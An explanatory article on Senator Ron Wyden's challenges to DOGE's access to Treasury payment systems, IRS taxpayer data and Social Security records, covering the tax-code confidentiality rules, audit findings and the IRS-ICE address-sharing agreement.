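# Ron Wyden on DOGE, taxpayer data and automated government decisions

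## Wyden, DOGE and the laws that protect federal data

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, is the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the US Senate Finance Committee. During 2025 and 2026 he challenged the Trump administration over who could see Americans' tax, payment and benefit records. Much of the dispute concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk that placed teams inside federal agencies. Wyden argues that officials need a lawful purpose to open a person's records, and that a president cannot override the tax code by executive order.

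Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren made the tax side of this argument in a February 17, 2025 letter to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published. As they read the law, only an authorized person may open a tax record, and only for an authorized purpose, so a job at the Treasury is not enough by itself to permit access.

### What a ranking member can do

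The Finance Committee writes tax law and oversees the Treasury, the IRS, Social Security and Medicare, so its jurisdiction covers many of the government's largest collections of personal data. But the majority holds most of the power to compel evidence, and a ranking member normally cannot issue a subpoena or call a hearing alone.

Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, the Treasury must give the committee any return that its chairman requests in writing, but the ranking member has no matching right. The committee must meet in closed session to receive anything that identifies a taxpayer. Separately, a whistleblower with lawful access to tax records may take them to the committee if that person believes they may reveal misconduct.

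That leaves Wyden with less forceful options. He can question nominees, write to agency heads and introduce bills. He can also ask for reviews from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, or from inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs.

These tools are only as useful as the answers senators receive. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, Frank Bisignano, the nominee to run the Social Security Administration, promised Senator Sheldon Whitehouse "a total review" of the agency's databases. Wyden and Whitehouse asked for an update that November, and a letter in January 2026 assured them that the systems were secure. Days later, a court filing revealed that DOGE staff at the agency had mishandled personal information and violated a court order. The two senators were still writing to Bisignano after DOGE had closed, according to FedScoop's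 *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'*.

Auditors can also fail to get the information they request. For *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), GAO asked 25 agencies about DOGE staff who had also held posts in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serves the White House. Ten had not supplied the information by late July 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions but provided no personnel records and did not respond to interview requests.

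### Executive Order 14158 and the case for direct access

President Trump created DOGE on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed an existing technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. It also moved the unit out of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and made it a separate part of the Executive Office of the President. Inside that unit, the order established a temporary organization with an 18-month agenda, rather than a department in the usual sense. Each agency head then had 30 days to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer.

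Whether DOGE staff worked for the White House or an agency matters legally because the tax code treats Treasury employees differently from White House staff. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office between January 2025 and January 2026, some of them on loan to or from other agencies. The count excludes team members who worked only for an agency. Musk's status was unclear. A White House official described him as a senior adviser to the President, while Trump called him the leader of the whole effort. He left in May 2025.

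The order told agency heads to give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, "to the maximum extent consistent with law". It displaced earlier executive orders and regulations only where a president can amend them directly. Wyden is right that the order could not override the tax code, but it did not purport to change any statute. The disagreement is over whether DOGE's work fell within an exception that Congress had already written.

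That depends on what DOGE's work was for, and its stated aims changed. Executive Order 14158 gives its purpose as modernizing federal technology and software, and does not mention fraud or spending cuts. A later order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), tied DOGE to a "transformation in Federal spending" on contracts, grants and loans.

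White House officials defended DOGE's access mainly as a way to fight fraud. "It takes direct access to the system to identify and fix it," the spokesman Harrison Fields said of waste, fraud and abuse, according to States Newsroom's *Democratic lawmakers question DOGE access to IRS and tax return information* (2025). Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, said DOGE would protect the data and wanted to make sure nobody was stealing money from the American people.

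This argument has some merit, because a reviewer who sees only an agency's own summaries will probably miss whatever the agency missed. But direct access to a system need not include access to named people's files. The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of government data, wrote in its *Request for Congressional Oversight of Federal Tax information Access and Protection* (2025) that political appointees typically work with records stripped of identifying details, and that even senior program managers may not see identifiable ones.

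DOGE has no clear end date. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, said that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralized entity. Federal employees who spoke to Fortune disagreed. One at the IRS called it a "shell company" whose people had moved into overseeing individual agencies (Rogelberg, 2025, *DOGE isn't dead*).

The temporary organization formally closed on July 4, 2026, the date set in the original order. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reports that DOGE had by then claimed savings of $215 billion, far short of its original goals. The order sets no end date for the US DOGE Service itself, and GAO noted that the service and agency staff could continue some of the same work.

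### The tax code's three barriers

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes returns and return information confidential unless the code authorizes their release. "Return information" includes a taxpayer's identity (name, mailing address and taxpayer number), the source and amount of income, whether the IRS is examining the return, and nearly anything else the agency collects to determine what a person owes. The term excludes data that cannot identify a taxpayer, even indirectly.

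The exceptions run to many pages and generally specify who may receive the information and why. Taxpayers can consent to a release. State tax agencies can obtain records to administer their own taxes, and Justice Department lawyers can obtain them for tax cases. Investigators of other crimes generally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer has filed, although Section 6103(i)(2) allows some disclosures on an agency's written request.

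Even the President must request a taxpayer's information in writing, personally sign the request, name the taxpayer and give a specific reason. The President may name employees of the White House Office to receive the information, and must file quarterly reports on such requests with Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. It is hard to see how anyone could use this procedure to give software engineers access to an entire database.

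Section 7213A makes it a crime for a federal employee to willfully inspect a tax return without authority. This applies even if the employee tells nobody and copies nothing, because the Internal Revenue Code defines inspection as "any examination" of the material. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine and a year in prison, and a convicted employee also loses their job. Unauthorized disclosure is a felony under Section 7213 and carries up to five years in prison, as the Data Foundation noted.

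Taxpayers can themselves sue the United States for damages under Section 7431 (*26 USC 7431*) if a federal employee unlawfully inspects or discloses their information, whether knowingly or through negligence. The government can therefore owe damages for carelessness even when no one has committed a crime. Such concerns extend beyond DOGE. In October 2026, Speck's *Three Intersections of Taxpayer Privacy and the IRS* drew attention to an inspector general's report on IRS employees' access to celebrities' tax information.

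Section 7217 bars the President, the Vice President, the staff of their executive offices and most cabinet-level officials from asking the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS watchdog. Both the improper request and the failure to report carry up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

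The Internal Revenue Code allows a few written requests, including those the Treasury Secretary makes because tax policy has changed. The ban applies to employees of the US DOGE Service, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, but not to a DOGE team member who works only for the Treasury, at least when that person acts alone.

In May 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote about a reported plan to settle Trump's $10 billion lawsuit against the IRS by ending audits of him, his family and his businesses. The ban on presidential requests to end audits does not cover the Attorney General, but the group argued that a request arising from a settlement with the President would still be an indirect request from him.

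In September, a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) cited Section 7217 in response to a New York Post report that Treasury officials were preparing to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning groups. The report alone is not enough to support that charge. The section covers the Treasury Secretary but not the Secretary's aides, so a violation would require evidence that the Secretary, or someone else the section covers, had asked the IRS, directly or through others, to investigate a particular group.

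Wyden traces these protections to Richard Nixon, who used the IRS against political enemies. He is right about Section 6103, which Congress rewrote in 1976, after Nixon's resignation. But the February 2025 letter wrongly counts the ban on White House influence over audits among the same reforms. Congress passed Section 7213A in 1997 and the ban, Section 7217, in 1998, more than twenty years after it rewrote Section 6103. According to Retirement Income Journal's *We've been here before*, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation explained the ban partly by saying that improper influence could harm taxpayers' view of the tax system.

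### One return, opened twice

An exception in Section 6103(h)(1) allows officers and employees of the Treasury, which includes the IRS, to inspect tax returns without a written request when their official duties require it for "tax administration". The Internal Revenue Code defines that term as carrying out and managing the tax laws, including assessment, collection and enforcement. For example, a Treasury employee assigned to audit a company may open its tax return under this exception.

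The next day the same employee opens the same return to see whether the company receives federal grants that the government could cut. The employee still works for the Treasury, but reducing grants is not tax administration, so Section 6103(h)(1) no longer applies, even if a supervisor assigned the task. Unless another exception applies, such as the company's consent, willfully viewing the return is an offence under Section 7213A. If the employee then sends the figures to a colleague at another agency, the disclosure rules apply as well.

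Real cases are less clear, because an engineer who repairs IRS software or an analyst who hunts for fraudulent refunds can plausibly claim to be helping to administer the tax laws. The question is then whether the job requires identifiable returns, since test data or anonymous records might be enough. The IRS's own manual is strict about the Integrated Data Retrieval System (IDRS), which employees use to look up taxpayers' accounts. The Data Foundation pointed out that users may open only the accounts their official duties require, and that personal curiosity is no excuse.

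### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main protection for other personal records, such as Social Security files. Wyden has sought to tighten it through a bill called the Privacy Act Modernization Act. The 1974 law covers any "system of records", a set of files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or number. An agency that creates or changes such a system must publish a notice. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), the notice must describe the types of data and people involved, the intended "routine" uses, and how individuals can review and correct their records.

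Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally may not release a record about a person without that person's written consent. Its own staff can see the record if their duties require it. The test for tax returns is similar, but it also limits the purpose to tax administration. The broadest exception for outsiders is "routine use", which lets an agency share records without consent if the new use is compatible with the reason it collected them, and if it has published that use and given the public 30 days to comment. An agency can therefore widen its own sharing by publishing a notice, subject to challenge in court. It cannot do that with tax returns, because only Congress can add an exception to Section 6103 of the tax code, so Wyden has a much stronger legal argument under the tax code than under the Privacy Act.

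Congress added rules for computer matching in 1988. They cover automated comparisons of databases to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover overpayments, and some comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. The agencies must sign a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority for the match, and an internal board at each agency must approve it. Matches for tax administration and some law enforcement matches are exempt. When a covered match shows that two databases disagree, the agency generally must verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding before cutting off benefits.

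## DOGE access to Treasury payment systems and IRS records

Wyden's dispute with the Treasury began in January 2025 and at first concerned payments. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service sends out tax refunds, Social Security benefits, federal salaries and money for contractors and states. In fiscal 2025 it made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion, more than 88 percent of all federal payments, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

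### How a federal payment moves

Each agency, not the Fiscal Service, decides whom to pay. The agency works out what it owes and enters a batch of payments in the Secure Payment System (SPS). A second official at the agency must certify the batch, which gives the Fiscal Service legal authority to pay. The Payment Automation Manager (PAM) then processes the batch and sends payment files to the Federal Reserve, which makes most of the payments electronically. Afterwards the Central Accounting Reporting System (CARS) records the spending.

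Payment files can reach PAM before the agency certifies them. The federal judge Jeannette Vargas explained in *Opinion and Order* (2025) that the files wait in a "landing zone" while the Fiscal Service checks for improper or fraudulent payments and tells the agency of any problems. The files contain Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and tax information, so even someone with read-only access can learn a great deal.

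### The "read-only" assurance

On January 31, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Musk's allies had sought access to the Treasury payment systems. David Lebryk, a career official who had recently served as acting Treasury Secretary, was leaving after a confrontation over the request. Wyden wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). The administration had just ordered a freeze on federal grants and loans, and Wyden feared that DOGE wanted access to the payment systems so it could withhold money illegally.

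Wyden also called Musk's business in China a national security risk. His car company, Tesla, runs its largest factory there and has borrowed from Chinese state-owned banks, and Chinese hackers had recently broken into the Treasury. In this part of the letter, Wyden assumed that Musk would see the data. GAO later identified two DOGE team members, neither of whom was Musk, with access to the payment systems between January 20 and April 11, 2025.

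The Treasury Department (2025) told senators on February 4 that staff working with Tom Krause, a software executive who led its DOGE team, would have "read-only access", so they could view data but not change it. The department compared this to the access it gives auditors, and described the work as an "operational efficiency assessment" that was not suspending or rejecting any agency's payments.

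Wyden (2025) replied on February 7 that this answer now looked "misleading and evasive". Wired had reported that Marko Elez, a DOGE engineer who had worked at Musk's companies, had read-write access to both PAM and SPS, which would have let him change or delete data. Wyden also cited a Talking Points Memo report of "extensive changes" to the systems' code. If Wired was right, he wrote, the Treasury had "deliberately misled or outright lied to Congress". Elez had resigned on February 6, after the Wall Street Journal linked him to racist social media posts.

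### What Elez could change

GAO's April 2026 audit does not name the two team members, but their job titles and employment dates match those Vargas gives for Krause and Elez. Elez did have read-write access, but only to one system, SPS, and for about a day. The Fiscal Service granted it on January 31 and corrected his access on February 1. He first logged in on February 5, during a guided session, and GAO found no evidence that he changed any data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General gives the same dates and did not count the episode as a formal finding, because Elez never used the extra access.

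Joseph Gioeli, a senior Fiscal Service official, had earlier given a different account under oath, while the agency was still reviewing its logs. In *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025), he told the court that staff had discovered the error on February 6 and that Elez had held read-write permissions during the session on February 5. Elez changed nothing in either account, but the accounts differ on whether he was ever logged in with the ability to make changes. GAO's dates are probably more accurate because it examined the account logs, but it does not explain the discrepancy.

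The cause of the error is also less clear than "by mistake" suggests. Whoever requested the access changed the request several times between read-only and read-write, and the last entry before approval was for read-write. Treasury officials told GAO that this had confused the administrator who set up the account. On that evidence, the administrator granted the access listed in the final entry. The Fiscal Service had no procedure for checking that a user's access matched what it had approved.

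The claim about code is less well supported. On January 28 the Fiscal Service gave Elez copies of the source code for PAM, SPS and a third system in a "sandbox", an isolated environment. Gioeli swore that Elez could edit those copies but could not publish the edits to the live systems. Talking Points Memo later conceded in *DOGE Treasury Update* that the court filings put "a different gloss" on its earlier report. GAO found that the DOGE team made no changes to the systems it accessed.

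The Treasury's February 4 statement about read-only access was accurate when written, according to GAO's dates, but it left out the earlier error. Its comparison with auditors was more misleading. Gioeli said the Fiscal Service had given auditors similar read-only access only to systems that do not handle payments, and with much less live data. Giving one person access to so many systems also went beyond past practice.

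### Weak controls around one user

GAO tested how the Fiscal Service had applied 14 selected security controls to Elez. The agency had fully implemented five and had implemented eight only in part or not at all. The remaining control did not apply because the DOGE team made no system changes.

The Treasury classed Elez's post as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security, but he worked on an interim clearance while his background investigation was unfinished. He left before completing his security training and never signed the agency's IT rules. Staff assumed he had signed them because he had a Fiscal Service laptop, which employees normally receive only after signing. Nobody held an exit interview with him to explain his continuing duty to protect the data.

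Some safeguards worked. The laptop logged his activity, blocked unauthorized software and stopped him from opening a USB device he had plugged in. GAO could not determine what he wanted the device for, and neither he nor Krause had answered its requests for comment.

The clearest breach came on January 30, when Elez emailed a payment spreadsheet without approval to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration, a separate agency. Krause had obtained the spreadsheet and sent it to Elez. It covered payments by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's foreign aid agency, and listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts paid to them. Elez had set a password on the file but included the password in the same email, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted.

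The Fiscal Service's monitoring tools were set up mainly to catch personal data leaving the government, so they missed a message to another agency. Staff found it only when they examined the laptop after Elez had left. Officials rated the disclosure "low risk" because the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers or addresses. The inspector general added that the agency's email policy was unclear about when such data needed encryption. Wyden's February letter had focused on write access, but strict read-only permissions would not have prevented this disclosure, because Elez sent the file the day before he received access to either PAM or SPS.

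Krause's access is harder to reconstruct than that of Elez, who could see more on his own but left a record that auditors could check. Krause had no account of his own, but he could ask Fiscal Service staff to open any payment system and show him specific data. This "over the shoulder" viewing produced no logs tied to him, and the agency could not give GAO a full list of the systems he had seen.

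The inspector general nevertheless called the Fiscal Service's controls "generally adequate". The two audits are compatible because they tested different things. GAO examined only the controls around Elez, a new political appointee with unusually broad access, and the usual process failed in his case. The inspector general sampled 20 users whose access had been granted or removed between October 2024 and February 2025, and found that staff had followed the relevant procedures for 19 of them. Fiscal Service officials said one Treasury employee had received the IT rules only after gaining access, because he had not gone through normal onboarding.

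The inspector general's audit also gives some support to the administration's view that the systems needed attention. Over two months, PAM paid about $23 billion in more than 560,000 payments with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as the same digit repeated nine times. Nearly all of these payments came from the IRS. An invalid number prevents the Treasury from checking whether the recipient owes the government money, but it does not make a payment fraudulent, and the auditors found no evidence of fraud. The agency had also never checked payments made through its international system against its list of debtors, although the system dates from 2004.

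Fiscal Service managers accepted the aims of all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. They agreed with three of GAO's six and did not say whether they agreed with the other three, partly because they regarded Elez as an employee of the Treasury rather than of the Fiscal Service.

### The foreign aid project

In his February 7 letter, Wyden also claimed that DOGE had sought access "not for an audit" but to manipulate the system for political ends. He relied on emails reported by the New York Times. On January 24 Dan Katz, the Treasury's chief of staff, wrote that DOGE needed access so that the department could pause foreign aid payments "as soon as possible". A career official objected that the Treasury had no legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified.

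GAO's findings support much of this. The Treasury had approved two kinds of DOGE project at the Fiscal Service but told senators about only one, which was to understand and improve how payments move. The other was to identify foreign aid payments and flag them for the State Department, following a presidential order to reevaluate US foreign aid. Wyden was therefore right that stopping payments was one purpose of the access, but wrong to imply that the review of the payment process was a pretext.

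The team first planned to intercept USAID's payment files in the landing zone. On January 27 the State Department decided to review those files before they reached the Treasury, so the team did not interrupt any USAID payments. Four days later the team and Fiscal Service staff began to look for files from four other government accounts that the foreign aid order might cover. They copied any matching files to a folder for the State Department to review, and Elez helped automate the search. On February 7 the process flagged four files, and the Treasury paid all of them the same day. On February 10 it flagged a fifth, and the State Department asked the Fiscal Service not to pay it.

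Holding one file was much less serious than the interruption to Social Security checks that Wyden had warned of in January, but it shows that DOGE had helped build a working way to stop payments within days of the Treasury's assurance. In a February 12 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Wyden, Warren and Senator Jack Reed compared the sworn statements from the court case with what Bessent and his department had told them. They concluded that the Treasury had "shaded the truth", which is a fairer charge than lying.

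Vargas did not settle whether the pauses were legal. The career official's objection concerned certified payments, while the landing zone receives files before certification, when an agency can still change its mind. Nineteen states sued on February 7, and another judge temporarily blocked DOGE's access the next day. On February 21 Vargas barred the Treasury's DOGE team from payment records containing personal or confidential financial information. But she refused to stop the team from developing ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the exposure of their bank details.

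The states had also alleged, relying largely on press reports, that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system. The government submitted evidence rebutting this, and Vargas noted that the case had changed markedly as a result.

The judge relaxed her ban on April 11, and on May 27 she allowed Krause and other team members into the payment systems if they completed the required training, according to Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative legal blog that quoted her order.

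### The claim of "over a year"

After both audits appeared, Warren and Wyden (2026) wrote to Bessent again on July 21, 2026. They asked what data Elez and Krause had seen, whether the Treasury had given improper access to anyone else, and when it would carry out the auditors' recommendations. They also addressed the weak point in the official account of the write access, asking whether Bessent would have found that access acceptable if the requester had meant to ask for it.

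The letter contains a serious error. Warren and Wyden cited GAO for the claim that a DOGE employee had been able to view, copy and print data in three payment systems "for over a year". But GAO found that Elez had access for about a week. He received access to PAM and SPS on January 31, 2025, and to CARS on February 3, and the Fiscal Service removed all of it on February 6. The senators or their staff may have misread GAO's summary, which gives the period as "between January 2025 and February 2025". Other DOGE employees could enter the systems later under the court's conditions, but the passage is plainly about Elez.

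Warren and Wyden also described his read-only access as "improper". GAO's criticism was narrower: the Fiscal Service had followed its own procedure for approving the access but had not completed several safeguards that should have come with it.

The senators asked for answers by August 4. The Treasury did not respond to a request for comment, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats press Bessent for answers on DOGE access to Treasury systems*. It does not appear to have published a reply since. GAO is preparing a second report on access to the payment systems after April 11, 2025.

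### The request for IRS records

By mid-February 2025 DOGE was also seeking access to the IRS. The Washington Post reported that the White House was pressing the agency to sign a memorandum of understanding that would give DOGE engineers access to its systems. Under the draft, Gavin Kliger, a DOGE team member at the government's personnel office, would work at the IRS for 120 days. The draft appeared to cover IDRS, the IRS's account look-up system.

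In their letter of February 17, which the Senate Finance Committee published, Wyden and Warren objected that DOGE had given no clear reason for needing return information. They asked for every draft agreement, the names of the DOGE staff involved, and an explanation of any access that Kliger had received. They also asked whether any taxpayer data had left government computers, and whether Section 6103, the tax code's confidentiality rule, protects tax information that passes through the Treasury payment systems PAM and SPS. They worried that a mistake by DOGE engineers in the middle of the filing season might delay refunds.

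The White House defended DOGE as it usually did, by saying that finding fraud requires direct access to the systems. At the IRS, that argument could justify a search for fraudulent refunds, but not a general search for government waste.

The final terms were much narrower than the draft. According to press reports later that week, Kliger would have read-only access to tax data from which the IRS had removed identifying details. Section 6103 does not cover such data, so access on those terms would have been lawful. Wyden and Warren had challenged proposed access, and the reports do not show that Kliger ever opened an individual's tax records. It is still unclear how the arrangement worked in practice. GAO's second report is also due to cover DOGE's access to other parts of the Treasury, including the IRS, from January 20, 2025 onward.

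### Social Security data and a bill to audit DOGE

The strongest evidence of mishandled data comes from the Social Security Administration. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff there had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for the purpose and did not know they were using. One team member had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to search voter rolls for fraud and overturn election results. Mike Crapo, the Finance Committee's Republican chair, joined Wyden in requesting a briefing and asking why the information had surfaced so late, according to FedScoop's *Senate Finance leaders press SSA on data practices following DOGE court filing*. Crapo's signature gave the request more weight because the chair has powers that Wyden lacks. The agency replied that career staff continuously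 monitor its systems. Charles Borges, its former chief data officer, had earlier alleged that DOGE put a copy of Numident, a database covering nearly every American, in a vulnerable cloud system. Months before the court filing, the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Crapo there was no evidence of unauthorized access to Numident, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* (2025). Borges's lawyer called the filing proof that he was right, but the Cloudflare episode appears to be a separate matter. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Whitehouse Demand Update on DOGE Infiltration of the Social Security Administration* (2026) cites a further whistleblower claim, so far unproven, that a DOGE employee copied agency data to a thumb drive for a new private employer.

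Wyden's proposed remedy is a government-wide audit. On July 30, 2025, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the *Pick Up After Your DOGE Act*, with Wyden and Warren as cosponsors. It would give the head of the US DOGE Service 30 days to list every agency whose systems or data DOGE teams had accessed. GAO would then look for security flaws in software that DOGE had installed, created or modified, starting with Social Security, the health agencies, the Treasury and the IRS. Agencies would have 90 days to fix any flaws it found. "It could take years to undo the damage," Wyden said, according to FedScoop. The bill went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and was still there in mid-2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. Its audits would miss much of what went wrong at the Treasury, where DOGE changed no software and the known breach was a spreadsheet sent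 by email.

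## Combining tax records and sharing them with immigration authorities

While DOGE teams sought access to individual systems, the administration wanted agencies to share more of their data. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, on "eliminating information silos". According to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the IRS watchdog TIGTA, the order aimed to remove barriers to federal workers' use of government data and to promote sharing between agencies. Like the order that created DOGE, it could not override the tax code.

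### Plans for a single database

The IRS has an ordinary reason to combine its records. TIGTA has called the agency's data stores "complex, voluminous, and fragmented", which makes them harder to share accurately and securely. Wyden was concerned about who else would use the combined records. On April 9, 2025, he and 17 other senators asked TIGTA to investigate a reported DOGE plan for a "mega-API", an interface through which other software could draw on IRS data. Their letter (Office of Senator Booker, 2025) also cited a proposed "omnibus" agreement that would let officials across the government check benefit rolls against tax data.

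A nonprofit that advises low-income taxpayers, a small-business association and two unions make similar allegations in a lawsuit, according to *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They say an IRS contractor is building one database that agency employees could search through a single interface. The contractor's original job, they say, was to help customer service staff look up basic information, but IRS leaders then rewrote its orders. They also cite a whistleblower who told Congress that the IRS was giving DOGE taxpayer information for a master database covering the whole government.

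The government denies having such a general policy. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly allowed this part of the case to continue because she found the allegations plausible, but she did not decide whether they are true.

### The letter to Palantir

On May 30, 2025, the New York Times reported that Palantir, a data-analysis software company, was helping the IRS create a "single, searchable database" of taxpayer records, and that the work had grown into a platform for sharing information between agencies. On June 17, Wyden, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and eight other Democrats wrote to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. They called the prospect of a shared "mega-database" a "surveillance nightmare" that would make it easier for the administration to spy on its enemies (Senate Finance Committee, 2025).

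The Democrats expected other agencies to use the pooled records for more than tax administration, which the tax code generally forbids. They also said that a database open to "a limitless number of purposes" would break the Privacy Act's rules on public notices and matching agreements. They warned that Palantir and its employees could face civil and criminal liability.

The argument is sound if the reports about sharing were right. But a database of any size would probably be lawful if only IRS staff could search it, and only for tax work. The letter called the project "brazenly illegal" but said only that the IRS would "likely" share the data. It did not identify a particular transfer or a match that lacked an agreement.

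Palantir replied the same day that it "is not building a master database" and was "neither conducting nor enabling mass surveillance of American citizens". In an earlier blog post, it had said it could not "proactively share data across federal government sources" or compile data on Americans "for its own purposes", according to Nextgov's *Democrats press Palantir about reported creation of IRS 'mega-database'*. Much of this concerns Palantir's own use of data, but Wyden was at least as worried about what agencies might do with its software. The company could be telling the truth about its own conduct even if its customers shared records unlawfully.

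Outsiders would struggle to settle the matter from the IRS's own files. TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026) counted 1,124 agreements under which outside organizations receive tax data, including 30 missing from the agency's main library. The procurement office could not list the companies that receive tax data under contract, though the technology office found 27 such contracts, for work like scanning documents. These gaps support Wyden's complaint about weak oversight, but they are not evidence of a government-wide database. Public accounts of Palantir's role at the IRS still rest largely on the 2025 press reports.

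### The Privacy Act Modernization Act

Wyden had already proposed stronger rules for personal records in general. The Privacy Act Modernization Act, which he released on March 31, 2025 with three other Democratic senators, would limit sharing to the minimum necessary for a lawful purpose that matches what the agency had said it would do with the records. The bill would also narrow the "routine use" exception by requiring each disclosure under it to be "appropriate and reasonably necessary", according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Merkley and Van Hollen Release Bill to Protect Americans* (2025).

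The bill would give courts more power to halt a program while a lawsuit is pending and let people recover damages for emotional distress. It would also make disclosing records for personal gain, commercial advantage or malicious harm a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. The bill has not become law. It would matter most for records the tax code does not cover, such as Social Security files. The IRS's largest known transfer to immigration authorities relied on an exception in the tax code and did not require a combined database.

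### What the IRS-ICE agreement allows

In February 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives' names and internet address data of about 700,000 people with standing deportation orders. IRS officials refused because the request did not meet legal requirements. Wyden and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto objected to "wholesale sharing" of tax data in a letter described in the Office of Senator Merkley's *Wyden, Merkley, Colleagues Demand Answers on DHS, DOGE Requests*. Many undocumented immigrants file returns using taxpayer numbers that the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The senators argued that sharing the data would punish these immigrants for obeying tax law.

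Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed a narrower agreement on April 7. It covers only addresses and relies on Section 6103(i)(2), which allows the IRS to release some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The main crime named in the agreement is failing to leave the country within 90 days of a final removal order. Being in the country unlawfully is usually a civil matter, so the agreement does not permit ICE to collect addresses simply to find people to deport.

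The appeals judge Harry Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, set out the steps. For each person, ICE must send:

- the name and address it already has, and the tax years it is asking about
- the criminal statute, the date of the removal order and the case number
- the specific reason the information is relevant to the investigation
- the identity of the ICE staff "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation.

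The IRS returns the request if it is incomplete or invalid. Otherwise, it searches for the person and sends back the last address on file, or "no match" if it cannot identify them, according to the unsealed text in American Oversight's *Here's What the Government Tried to Keep Hidden* (2025). ICE staff may use the address only for the criminal case. Section 6103(i)(2) also requires the request to come from the head of the agency or its inspector general.

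ICE must give the IRS an address for a person before it can get the address the IRS has on file. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to help investigators who already know whom they are looking for, since the IRS may have a more recent address. It also makes it harder to use tax records as a general directory.

### The government's case and Wyden's objection

The legal dispute began with whether ICE could ask for an address and nothing else. Section 6103(i)(2) does not cover "taxpayer return information", meaning what taxpayers send to the IRS, and an address usually comes from the taxpayer. But under a later sentence in the same provision, a taxpayer's identity, which includes a mailing address, does not count as taxpayer return information for this purpose. The government argued that the text therefore plainly allowed such requests. A Treasury official said the agreement rested on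 "longstanding authorities granted by Congress", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Revenue Service agrees to send immigrant tax data to ICE*.

The IRS had long read the law differently. Its manual still said in 2025 that "requests for addresses only are invalid".

Wyden objected mainly to the scale of the data sharing. The April 9 letter described Section 6103(i)(2) as an exception for active investigations that senior officials approve one by one. The IRS had made 14,640 disclosures for all such investigations in 2022 and 30,538 in 2023. Press reports suggested that ICE might seek data on as many as seven million people, and the senators doubted that it could have a valid reason in so many cases.

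The IRS routinely shares large amounts of tax data. It made more than 35 billion disclosures to federal, state and local agencies in 2024, according to TIGTA, and most of its sharing agreements help states and localities administer their own taxes. Its sharing with immigration authorities was new because the agency used an exception designed for named investigators and specific cases to process a list of more than a million people.

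### From seven million people to 47,289 addresses

ICE made its first request under the agreement in mid-June 2025, covering its "full alien population" of more than seven million people. An ICE official told the IRS that "the primary goal" was to "enrich" ICE's data with the most recent addresses. That explanation undercut the claim that ICE was pursuing individual criminal cases. The IRS again refused, partly because the head of ICE had not made the request and ICE had not adequately identified the investigators.

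On June 27 ICE asked again, this time for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS lawyer who had overseen the previous refusal told staff to send nothing until he approved it. According to Kollar-Kotelly's opinion, Treasury officials then told the IRS to get approval from a different official, who gave it the same day.

The IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses on August 7, fewer than 4 percent of the number requested. TIGTA calculated that they belonged to about 46,965 people. ICE had requested addresses for about 42 times as many people as the IRS's disclosures covered for all such investigations in 2023, but the IRS released only about one and a half times that year's total. ICE had named a single employee as "personally and directly engaged" in all roughly 1.28 million investigations.

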